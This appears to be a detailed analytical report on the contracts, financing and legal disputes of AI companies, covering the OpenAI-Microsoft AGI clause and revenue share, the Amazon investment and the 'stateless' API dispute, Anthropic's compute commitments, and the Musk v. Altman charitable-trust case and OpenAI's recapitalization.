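OpenAI's board had the power to declare AGI and a lot to gain from doing so, since the declaration could have ended the rights of Microsoft, its largest partner. Microsoft would have had a strong incentive to call the declaration premature, and contract law generally requires a party with this kind of discretion to use it in good faith. A judge might then have had to decide whether an AI system qualified as AGI under a contract worth billions. Even without a lawsuit, Microsoft could not be sure how long it would have access to the models its products relied on.

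The companies reportedly tried to make the test more concrete in a 2023 agreement. According to documents that The Information obtained and Willison cites, it defined AGI as the point where OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but the test still required a forecast because the systems only had to be *able* to generate that profit. Microsoft could in principle have lost its rights before it received its share of the money.

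The expert panel made the decision more independent but did not change the definition. OpenAI still chose when to declare AGI, and the October announcement did not specify who would appoint the experts or whether anyone could appeal. A party that expected to lose on the definition could have contested the appointments.

Fixed dates remove most of this. Neither company can bring the 2030 date forward by making a declaration, and neither has to prove anything about a model to know whether a payment is due. The disadvantage for OpenAI's mission is that if OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft can use it for up to four more years, which the original clause would have prevented. In October 2025 OpenAI attached "appropriate safety guardrails" to Microsoft's use of such models, and an assessor should find out what they are and whether they still apply after the April amendment.

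A contract with fixed dates can still contain other vague terms. OpenAI's products must ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Foley paraphrases this as Microsoft being unable or unwilling, but the announcement uses "and". It is unclear whether OpenAI would be free to launch elsewhere first if Microsoft could support the capabilities but chose not to. The full contract may be clearer than the announcement.

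### What a 20% revenue share costs

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, up to a total of $38 billion, according to AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal*. Neither number appears in the companies' own announcements. This share is easy to confuse with a separate 20% that Microsoft paid OpenAI under the old terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the older share came from Microsoft's earnings from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, and those payments have stopped.

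OpenAI reportedly expects $36 billion of revenue in 2026. If all of it counts, Microsoft's share is $7.2 billion. If revenue stayed at that level through 2030, OpenAI would pay Microsoft $36 billion over the five years and would not reach a $38 billion cap. If revenue instead grew by 50% a year, OpenAI would reach the cap early in 2029, after $190 billion of total revenue. Without a cap, it would pay about $95 billion by the end of 2030, so the cap would save it about $57 billion.

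The cap is worth either nothing or a great deal, depending on growth, and its published description omits details needed to value it. The $38 billion is only a reported figure, and it may or may not include payments from before April 2026. If $10 billion of earlier payments counted, OpenAI would finish paying in 2028 in the same growth example. The companies also haven't said whether a sale through another cloud counts at the price the customer pays or at what OpenAI receives after fees. In October 2025 they agreed to spread the payments over a longer period, and it is unclear how that fits with an end date of 2030.

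### The dispute over OpenAI's deal with Amazon

Amazon agreed on 27 February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. GeekWire reported that on the same day OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks). The $50 billion was the investment alone, as BTW Media's *Microsoft weighs legal challenge over Amazon OpenAI cloud deal* points out, but press reports often called the whole arrangement a $50 billion cloud deal.

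Whether OpenAI's deal with Amazon broke Microsoft's contract depended largely on the word "stateless". In a stateless API, a program sends a request and gets an answer, and the connection ends. A stateful service keeps a record of earlier work, which an agent needs if it pauses for a manager's approval and resumes the next day. OpenAI and Amazon were building a stateful service to run on AWS. According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, Microsoft's exclusive right covered only stateless APIs, so the new service fell outside it.

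Techzine's *Microsoft is considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Microsoft took a broader view, under which all access to OpenAI's models had to go through Azure. The October 2025 announcement gives that view some support, because it reserves for Azure the "API products" that OpenAI develops with third parties and does not limit them to stateless ones. A stateful service also has to call a model, and under the February statement any stateless calls that came out of the Amazon collaboration stayed on Azure.

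In the same statement, however, Microsoft had accepted the narrower word "stateless" and welcomed the partnership with Amazon. If a court had found the contract ambiguous, OpenAI could have used the statement as evidence of what both sides understood it to mean. *Microsoft Weighs Legal Action as OpenAI Deepens AWS Partnership* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reported that Microsoft believed the deal broke the "spirit, if not the letter" of its agreement. Courts mostly enforce the letter of a contract between two large companies with good lawyers. *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (Carey, 2026) reported that in public Microsoft only repeated the line about stateless APIs.

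Microsoft never sued, so no court decided what "stateless" covered, and the breach remains an allegation from unnamed sources. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's plans for AWS prompted the April renegotiation, which Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, the two chief executives, handled personally. Microsoft gave up exclusivity and stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, and a declaration of AGI could no longer end the share Microsoft receives from OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) reports that Amazon announced the next day that it would offer OpenAI's models to its customers.

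### How Amazon staged its investment

OpenAI may have had more at stake in that dispute than its sales on AWS. Amazon was to pay $15 billion at the end of March and had committed the other $35 billion subject to conditions, which Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) sets out. Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but had to buy them once OpenAI reached certain milestones or listed its shares in the United States. If neither had happened by the end of 2028, the commitment would lapse.

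Under the commitment letter attached to its *Form 8-K* (2026), Amazon had five business days to pay after a milestone. For a listing, it had until four weeks after OpenAI's notice or five business days after the public filing, whichever was later. Amazon did not have to buy if OpenAI had become insolvent or agreed to sell itself, or if regulators had not given the necessary approvals. Amazon redacted the milestone, the "Specified Event" that could suspend its duty to pay, and the conditions concerning its commercial agreements with OpenAI.

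Boardroom Alpha, which republishes company filings, reproduces the terms on breach. Either side could ask a Delaware court to order the other to complete the purchase. Except for fraud or wilful misconduct, a claim for money could not exceed the part of the $35 billion that Amazon had not yet paid. If Amazon had paid $20 billion and then refused to continue, OpenAI could have claimed at most $15 billion, however much it had lost by cancelling data centres. The parent company also guaranteed the payment, which matters because the buyer named in the letter is a subsidiary that may own very little.

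Amazon's $35 billion commitment would also end if its collaboration agreement with OpenAI, which is not public, validly ended. If Microsoft had won an order blocking distribution of Frontier through AWS, Amazon might have had grounds to end the collaboration or to rely on one of the redacted conditions. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to settle with Microsoft, even if its lawyers thought the claim was weak.

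Amazon ended up paying early. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amazon invested $13.7 billion of the commitment in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion by 31 July. OpenAI had not listed, and Amazon did not explain why it paid. Some had speculated that the secret milestone was AGI, but Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop when it reaches AGI. A milestone would normally have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, so the partial payment suggests that Amazon bought the first part by choice, though it could also mean that regulators had cleared only some of the shares. Either way, OpenAI now has the money and no longer bears the risk in the letter, but it still has years of AWS spending ahead.

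### What Anthropic owes for computing

Anthropic's largest cloud contracts are commitments to buy compute. The amounts rose between the confidential draft of its prospectus and the public version in October. Reuters described the draft in September (*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, CNA), and Bloomberg covered the public version (*Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, Hindustan Times).

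| Supplier | September draft | October prospectus | Period in the draft | Average per year, October figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $111.1 billion | $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $15.6 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $6.8 billion |
| Total | $252.5 billion | $269.4 billion | | $33.4 billion |

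The October total is almost 59 times Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. This ratio exaggerates the risk because it compares up to ten years of costs with one year of sales, and sales have grown a great deal since. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year. Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year. The three commitments would take about half of that annual revenue.

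In the draft, Anthropic also had about $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with Broadcom, a chip designer. Neither side could cancel them except after a default. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by more than half from its third-quarter pace to cover that cost, before paying salaries and the fees it owes to cloud resellers.

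Anthropic could afford an average of $33 billion a year and still run short if the minimums rise steeply towards 2030, so an assessor also needs the amount due in each year. Anthropic redacted even the total from its public prospectus, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. MarketWatch's estimate of $807 billion includes possible spending as well as firm commitments.

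Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes a "true-up" clause in the Amazon contract. If Anthropic used only $80 billion of the $110 billion in services by April 2036, it would owe Amazon the other $30 billion in cash. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract, and its agreement with Microsoft has a similar exception, so a fall in demand for Claude would not let it cancel either one.

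The xAI contracts are much less rigid. Their total value in the draft is up to $84.5 billion, but Anthropic can cancel most of that with 90 days' notice. At the first contract's price of $1.25 billion a month, three months would cost less than $4 billion. An assessor should therefore sort commitments by how much the company would still owe after giving notice, and check whether it may resell capacity it does not need.

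### Suppliers that fund their own customers

Critics call some of these arrangements "circular deals" because the supplier gets its own money back and reports it as revenue. Outsiders may mistake that revenue for a sign of independent demand.

Anthropic has several arrangements of this kind. Mint reports that Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion instalments, and Anthropic qualifies for each one by reaching a computing capacity milestone. AMD, another chip maker, committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply computing capacity that CNA reports should exceed $20 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, relaying Fortune, lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

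The suppliers also become exposed to their customers. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income for the second quarter, mainly from its investments in Anthropic, almost twice its operating income of $27.5 billion. Foley notes that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. If demand for AI fell sharply, a supplier could lose orders and have to write down its investment in the same quarter. It might then be less able to fund the customer when the customer most needed the money.

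The argument for these contracts is that computing capacity is scarce and the demand for it is real. Anthropic told investors that future demand will be "limited principally by the availability of compute", and that customers already want more than it can supply. A company in that position has good reason to reserve capacity years ahead, as does a supplier to help pay for building it. Anthropic made this statement in a document meant to sell its shares, but the company's accounts support it. In the first half of 2026, its revenue of $16.3 billion was nearly twice what it spent on computing and infrastructure.

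Anthropic's cash is even better evidence, because at the end of June the company still had about 93% of the money it had raised, counting short-term investments. Most of the investors' money therefore cannot have gone back to suppliers, and customers were paying for most of Anthropic's computing through mid-2026.

This does not show whether customers will pay for the capacity in 2033. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead of the revenue that capacity supports, but it has signed contracts lasting seven to ten years. Its growth had slowed by the third quarter, and almost half of its revenue still came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most of that revenue may come from independent businesses that buy through a cloud account, but an assessor should separate those sales from anything the three companies bought for their own use.

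The concern is stronger at OpenAI, which still needs outside money to pay its suppliers. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors calculates that Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving its customers. If this is right, much of the money OpenAI raises from one strategic investor may go to another.

### When an investor fails

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, had bought shares in Anthropic the year before. Smalera puts the stake at roughly 8% and reports that the bankruptcy estate sold it to institutional buyers in 2024 for $884 million, although that sum may not include every sale.

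FTX's collapse did not take money out of Anthropic. FTX had already paid for its shares, and a shareholder's creditors can claim the shares but not the company's money. Anthropic kept its contracts, and its directors owed the same duties as before. An investor's creditors can sometimes try to recover the purchase price, especially if the money was stolen, but a company that gave fair value in good faith has a strong defence.

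The bankruptcy did change who owned the shares and when they were sold. An estate has to raise money for creditors and cannot wait indefinitely for a better price. An 8% stake would have been worth about $77 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, although new share issues would have reduced the percentage by then. The company may also have little say over who buys the shares, so an assessor should check for transfer limits and whether any veto or board seat passes to the new owner. For example, a forced sale of Amazon's stake in Anthropic would generally give the buyers votes that Amazon lacks.

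An investor that went bankrupt halfway through a staged investment would do much more damage than one that had already paid in full. The company would probably have to join the other creditors and might recover only part of the next instalment. If the investor also ran the company's data centres, its failure could interrupt training and customer service. FTX supplied no computing capacity to Anthropic, so its bankruptcy is a poor guide to what would happen if Amazon or Google got into financial trouble.

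## Enforcing a charity's claim on an AI company

Microsoft and Amazon can sue OpenAI if it breaks its contracts with them, but the public that a charity serves has no such contract, so somebody else has to sue on its behalf. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was one of its largest early donors, tried to do so in *Musk v. Altman*. He filed the case in federal court in August 2024 against OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and later added Microsoft. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. No court has decided whether OpenAI misused charitable assets.

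Anthropic has never had a nonprofit parent, so it is much less exposed to this kind of case. Its planned Public Benefit Fund will have charitable assets, but these will be Anthropic shares, not the company itself.

### When a gift becomes a trust

A charitable trust claim is an allegation that someone used assets given for a charitable purpose for something else. Under California law, such a trust exists only if the donor showed an intention to create it, there is property for it to hold, and its purpose is charitable. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift to a hospital to support medical research does, even if the hospital already does medical research.

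Reports differ on how much Musk gave OpenAI. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) puts the total at over $44 million. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sent the case to trial, puts it at about $38 million. That total includes $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent, which Musk paid until September 2020. The lower figure is safer to use because the judge took it from undisputed evidence.

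Musk says he donated on the condition that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and be open source, meaning that it would publish its technology. He had no written contract. At a hearing in February 2025, the judge said it was a lot of money to invest "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025).

Musk's main evidence is a set of emails. In September 2017 he told his co-founders either to continue as a nonprofit or to do something on their own, and said he would stop funding them until they committed to stay. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member who worked for Musk.

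Brockman's private notes made those assurances look doubtful. In November 2017 he wrote that he and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever really wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. He added that if they told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and converted three months later, "then it was a lie".

These notes are damaging, but they are better evidence of dishonesty than of a trust. Musk had already given most of the money by then. After he left the board in February 2018, he paid just under $10 million more, all for rent, so only about a quarter of his donations could have depended on what the others told him the previous autumn. For the rest, he needed evidence that the conditions existed when he gave the money.

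OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk's donations came without conditions, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The defence also argued that Musk had wanted a for-profit arm, provided that he controlled it. In early 2018 he proposed taking a majority stake in such an arm or merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, but the other founders refused, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

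That history weakens the claim that nonprofit status was a condition of his gifts but does not disprove it, because a donor can propose new terms and still expect the old ones to apply if nobody accepts. In March 2025 the judge called the existence of a trust a "toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's conversion while the case went on. By January 2026 she had seen much more evidence, including Brockman's notes, and ruled that the question had to go to trial.

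### Directors' duties and private enrichment

The fiduciary duty of a charity's directors covers everything the charity owns, including gifts that came without conditions. Even if Musk attached no conditions to his donations, OpenAI's directors could not spend them on whatever they liked. They could put assets into a business, but they had to be able to show that the charity received fair value and that the arrangement served the charity's purpose.

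The obvious transfer to examine is the one in 2019, when OpenAI's nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to OpenAI LP, its new profit-making arm. In return, the nonprofit kept control and a right to profits above the investors' cap. An OpenAI witness put that cap at "north of $250 billion".

Musk's lawyers argued that this left the nonprofit as a shell. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the result to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The defence could point to what the charity now owns. If the OpenAI Foundation holds about 22% of the company, its stake was worth roughly $187 billion at the March 2026 valuation, almost 5,000 times what Musk gave. But a court judging the directors would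 ask whether the terms were fair given what they knew in 2019, and the stake's later value would not settle that question.

Federal tax law also bars a charity from passing its earnings to insiders, though it may pay reasonable salaries and own a company whose employees become rich. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Brockman disclosed at trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. An assessor would need to know who approved the stake, whether those people also received equity, and what the charity got in exchange, because the size of the stake does not prove a breach.

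OpenAI's management knew about the problem by February 2022, when Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft. One stated aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk", which in tax law is the risk that a charity serves private interests. The phrase could be an admission that the structure was already exposed to this risk, or it could describe ordinary tax planning.

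The Internal Revenue Service can enforce the tax rule by taxing insiders who take too much and by revoking the charity's exemption, but a donor cannot sue under the rule. Musk instead sued for unjust enrichment, which requires proof that the defendants received a benefit and unjustly kept it at somebody else's expense. He based the claim on OpenAI's failure to honour an implied agreement.

### Who has standing

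State attorneys general are the main enforcers of charitable trusts. In California, a charity's own directors and officers can also sue, and the attorney general can authorise a private person to sue in the state's name. Directors know the most about a charity's affairs, but they generally lose the right to sue when they leave the board. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, so the judge held that his standing had to come from an interest in OpenAI's assets.

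Donors in California have a narrower right. Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust there. That year, in *Holt*, the state's Supreme Court let people with a "special interest" in a trust sue as well, partly because an attorney general cannot supervise every charity. In 2005 an appeal court applied this rule to a donor who had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The university had accepted the money and then failed to appoint anyone who met the terms of the gift.

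OpenAI argued that these cases did not help Musk. It relied on the 1959 edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of American trust law that judges often follow. Under that edition, donors could not sue unless they had some special interest, but the 2012 edition lists them among those who may sue. Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer edition and held that Musk had standing.

The judge also rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk had given up any legal interest in his donations by making them through intermediaries. He gave first through YC.org, a charity that accepted gifts for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and later through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gives up ownership of the money and keeps only the right to recommend where it goes. The judge replied that Musk had recommended OpenAI and the funds had followed his advice, and that accepting OpenAI's argument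 would make a large share of charitable gifts unenforceable.

The trial judge, Gonzalez Rogers, did rule on donors' standing, although The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* concluded that the question remains open. The verdict did not settle it, and no appeal court has ruled on it in this case. Her ruling may be overturned on appeal. The UCLA donor had written terms, including a plan for where the money would go if the university broke them, while Musk relies on emails. Courts in other states may also prefer the older rule. Gonzalez Rogers applied California law to OpenAI, a Delaware corporation, because its headquarters, assets and main activities are in California.

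California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit in 2025, and Musk, who had hoped for the office's support, complained that it appeared to "misapprehend" his claims, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. The office's decision not to join was not a finding that his claims were wrong.

OpenAI could not defend itself at trial by arguing that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had let its recapitalization proceed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) excluded their decisions from the evidence shown to the jury because nobody from either office would be there to answer questions. California's agreement with OpenAI also provided that it had "no impact on any other case". A company that has satisfied its regulators can therefore still face a donor's lawsuit over the same events.

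### When the clock starts

A claimant must sue within a limitation period. Under California law, Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He filed in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. International Business Times Australia gives a third cut-off date, November 2021, which probably applies to Microsoft because Musk added the company to the case in November 2024.

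Under the discovery rule, the limitations period can begin after the wrongful act, when the claimant learns of the wrong or has good reason to know of it, so a person cannot extend the period by ignoring clear signs. The central question was therefore what Musk knew, or should have worked out, before August 2021.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September 2017 | Musk threatens to stop funding OpenAI. He later testified that he began to suspect a swindle that year. |
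| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for OpenAI LP. Musk does not reply. |
| March 2019 | Altman sends him the draft announcement of OpenAI LP. Musk asks him to make clear that Musk has no financial interest in it. |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment. |
| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft". He makes his last payment for the office. |
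| August 2021 | Cut-off date for the charitable trust claim |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion. |
| August 2024 | Musk files the federal lawsuit. |

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden the extent of the change. Altman told him in March 2019 that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit". The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the size of the profit cap or the transfer of almost all the nonprofit's intellectual property. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until the 2023 investment removed the cap.

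The 2023 agreement still capped Microsoft's return at $60 billion on its $10 billion investment, but the cap would rise by 20% a year from January 2025. After ten increases, it would be about $372 billion. Musk could fairly argue that a cap growing this fast restrained very little, although OpenAI was also entitled to say that the investment remained capped.

Musk's public comment of September 2020 was probably his biggest difficulty. He may not have known the details, but a donor who believes one company has captured his charity has good reason to start asking questions. OpenAI had argued before trial that the claims were too late, but the judge refused to dismiss them on that ground. At that stage she had to view the evidence in Musk's favour, and he had enough to require a trial.

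### The claim against Microsoft

Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting OpenAI's breach by investing $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. To win, he had to prove that OpenAI's leaders had breached a duty to him, that Microsoft actually knew of the breach, and that it gave them substantial help. He could prove Microsoft's knowledge with circumstantial evidence, but showing that it had a vague suspicion would not be enough.

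One of Musk's best documents was an early 2018 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who had just seen OpenAI's commercial plans. Scott wondered whether the big donors knew of the plans, and could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that it could become closed and profit-making. Musk also had notes of an October 2020 meeting at which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company needed to think through Musk's view of a "closed" OpenAI.

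Microsoft replied that no witness had described anyone telling it about duties to Musk. OpenAI had also assured Microsoft in each investment agreement that the deal broke no obligation to anyone else. The judge accepted that this evidence helped Microsoft but did not accept that it ended the case. For other investors in charity-controlled companies, a written assurance from the company is useful but does not negate what their own executives wrote in emails.

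An investor found liable could lose far more than it gained from its own misconduct. Microsoft objected that Musk's damages expert had not distinguished what it gained through its own wrongdoing from what it gained through OpenAI's. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the objection because a party that knowingly helps with a breach is liable for the harm it contributed to. The jury would have had to decide which of the investments, if any, caused that harm.

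Microsoft defeated two other claims in January. The interference claim failed because Musk had dropped the contract claim it depended on, and the other failed because he could not show that Microsoft had received any benefit directly from him.

### What Musk wanted the court to order

When someone has misused a charity's assets, judges can order the return of property, remove the people responsible and cancel transactions. They can also order disgorgement, which makes a wrongdoer give up its profits even if they are much larger than the claimant's loss. Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the recapitalization, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay their gains to OpenAI's charity rather than to him.

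News reports put the amount at up to $134 billion, $150 billion or $180 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes the highest figure to CNBC. The lowest is the easiest to trace, because Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, linked $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, which is about 3,500 times what Musk gave.

Wazzan attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions, based partly on Musk's share of its funding before he left in 2018. OpenAI and Microsoft objected to that range and accused Wazzan of double-counting Microsoft's stake. The judge let him testify but stressed that she was deciding whether his method was reliable enough to hear, not whether she agreed with it. His percentages look vulnerable because OpenAI released ChatGPT almost five years after Musk left the board and paid for its later growth with billions from other investors.

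Cancelling the recapitalization would have been even harder. By the time of the trial, investors with no part in the dispute had committed $122 billion to the restructured company, and courts are reluctant to take property from people who paid a fair price in good faith. An order to transfer money or shares to the Foundation would have been more practical.

### The trial and the verdict

Gonzalez Rogers divided the trial into a liability phase, heard by nine jurors, and a remedies phase, which she reserved for herself. Musk's claims were equitable, the kind a judge normally decides without a jury, so the jury's verdict was only advisory and she could have rejected it.

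The trial lasted three weeks in April and May 2026. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Nadella testified, and former directors described Altman's 2023 dismissal. The jury had to consider Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the claim against Microsoft. His fraud claims were no longer before the jury by then.

The jurors deliberated for less than two hours on Monday 18 May and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Under the verdict form, they had to consider the time limit first and go no further on any claim they found late. They therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached one, or whether anyone had been unjustly enriched.

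The judge was hearing Wazzan's evidence on remedies when the verdict arrived. She adopted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. According to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss "on the spot". A written order followed on 20 May.

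### What the verdict changes for OpenAI, donors and attorneys general

Both sides overstated the verdict. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it a substantive decision and said the jurors had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts". The jurors rejected his account of when he learned of the alleged wrong, but made no finding about the promises. Musk wrote that there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that the only issue was when. The jury did not find that either. It found that his claim was late, which does not imply that the claim was otherwise valid.

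The verdict is a large practical benefit to OpenAI, which is preparing to sell shares to the public. Unless an appeal succeeds, Musk can no longer use these claims to undo the recapitalization or remove OpenAI's executives. But OpenAI has no ruling that the 2019 transfer or the recapitalization was lawful, and it should not describe the verdict to investors as one.

Other donors were not parties, so the verdict does not bind them. Each would have to prove the conditions on their own gift and when they learned of the breach. The three-year limit might start later for a donor who never received Altman's drafts than it did for Musk, but OpenAI announced its profit-making arm in 2019, and few donors could explain having missed the news. A donor who objects only to the October 2025 recapitalization might have until October 2028 to sue, though OpenAI would probably reply that the real change had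 happened years earlier.

Most donors would lose even if they sued in time, because they gave for general purposes. A few gifts with written restrictions could matter more than thousands of ordinary donations, so an assessor should ask for every gift agreement that restricts how the charity may use the money, and for correspondence with the largest donors about the charity's legal form.

The attorneys general can act independently of Musk's case. California's attorney general generally has ten years to bring a charitable trust action, so the deadline for challenging the 2019 transfer could be as late as 2029. The office let the recapitalization proceed, so it would find it awkward to challenge that transaction without new facts. Its position would be much stronger if OpenAI had concealed something or later broke its commitments.

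### Why an appeal had not begun

On the day of the verdict, Musk's lawyers promised to appeal, but a party can normally appeal only after a final judgment on the whole case. His other claims, mainly under antitrust law, are still before the same judge. On 19 May his lawyers asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed. Rule 54(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows this if the judge finds "no just reason for delay".

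She had not ruled on the request, and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, when a law-firm commentary reviewed the case after its August filings (Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026)). No ruling or notice had been reported by October 2026. Musk may still intend to appeal, since his time to file generally starts with the final judgment. Reports that he has already gone to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concern a separate case in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

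An appeal would be difficult. The date by which Musk should have discovered the alleged breach is a question of fact, and appeal courts overturn a trial judge's factual findings only if they are clearly wrong. He would have a better chance with a question of law, for example by arguing that the 2023 investment was a new breach with its own three-year period. He could also object to how quickly the judge adopted the verdict. Federal rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to make her own findings of fact, though appeal courts usually respond to inadequate findings by sending the case back for better ones.

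A successful appeal would only return the charitable trust claim to the trial court, where Musk would still have to prove that his gifts had conditions and that OpenAI broke them. The parties may settle first. In July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, to try to resolve the entire dispute, including the claims that have no final judgment yet. A settlement would probably leave the question of Musk's gifts permanently undecided.

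## Reviewing the restructuring of a charity-controlled company

State attorneys general supervise charitable assets, so a charity that controls a company cannot restructure it as freely as an ordinary owner can. The reviewer has to determine whether the charity receives at least as much value as it gives up and whether it keeps the powers it needs to carry out its purpose.

Many charities can sell an asset at a fair price and still serve their purpose. A charity that sells its hospital, for example, can pay for medical care elsewhere. Money is a poorer substitute for control at OpenAI, because the nonprofit exists to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a charity with billions of dollars but no control could not stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model. Control is also worth money, so a charity that gives it up should receive more than one that keeps it.

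### How the first plan became the recapitalization

OpenAI (2024) published its first restructuring plan on 27 December. The profit-making arm would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would own some of these shares and spend the proceeds on charitable work, but it would no longer oversee the business. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a coalition that opposed the plan, describes the proposed charity as entirely separate from the company, with no explicit connection to AI safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, feared a well-funded charity would give the business too much freedom to become a "normal company".

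OpenAI said it needed the change to raise money. Its lawyers told California's attorney general in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because OpenAI could not offer them ordinary shares. The investors who did take part had made their money conditional on a prompt change of structure. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, a critical account of the deal, puts the amount OpenAI might have had to repay at $26.6 billion. The nonprofit's directors therefore decided under pressure from a conversion deadline.

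Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and California's, Rob Bonta, was also examining the plan. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the reversal to pressure from both offices. The plan still removed the profit caps. Obsolete argues that the final version gave OpenAI most of what it had wanted from the start, although the press and the public treated the May announcement as a victory for its opponents.

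The value of the nonprofit's stake took longer to settle. In September, the board's chair said it would exceed $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). When the recapitalization closed on 28 October, the nonprofit held 26%, which the chair valued at about $130 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to further shares if the company's value rises far enough.

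### Musk's bid and the coalition's petition

Elon Musk made the only public offer for the charity, bidding $97.4 billion in February 2025. OpenAI's board refused. On 9 April a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to block the restructuring, have the charitable assets properly valued, and move them to charities independent of OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the petitioners based the valuation they wanted on Musk's bid.

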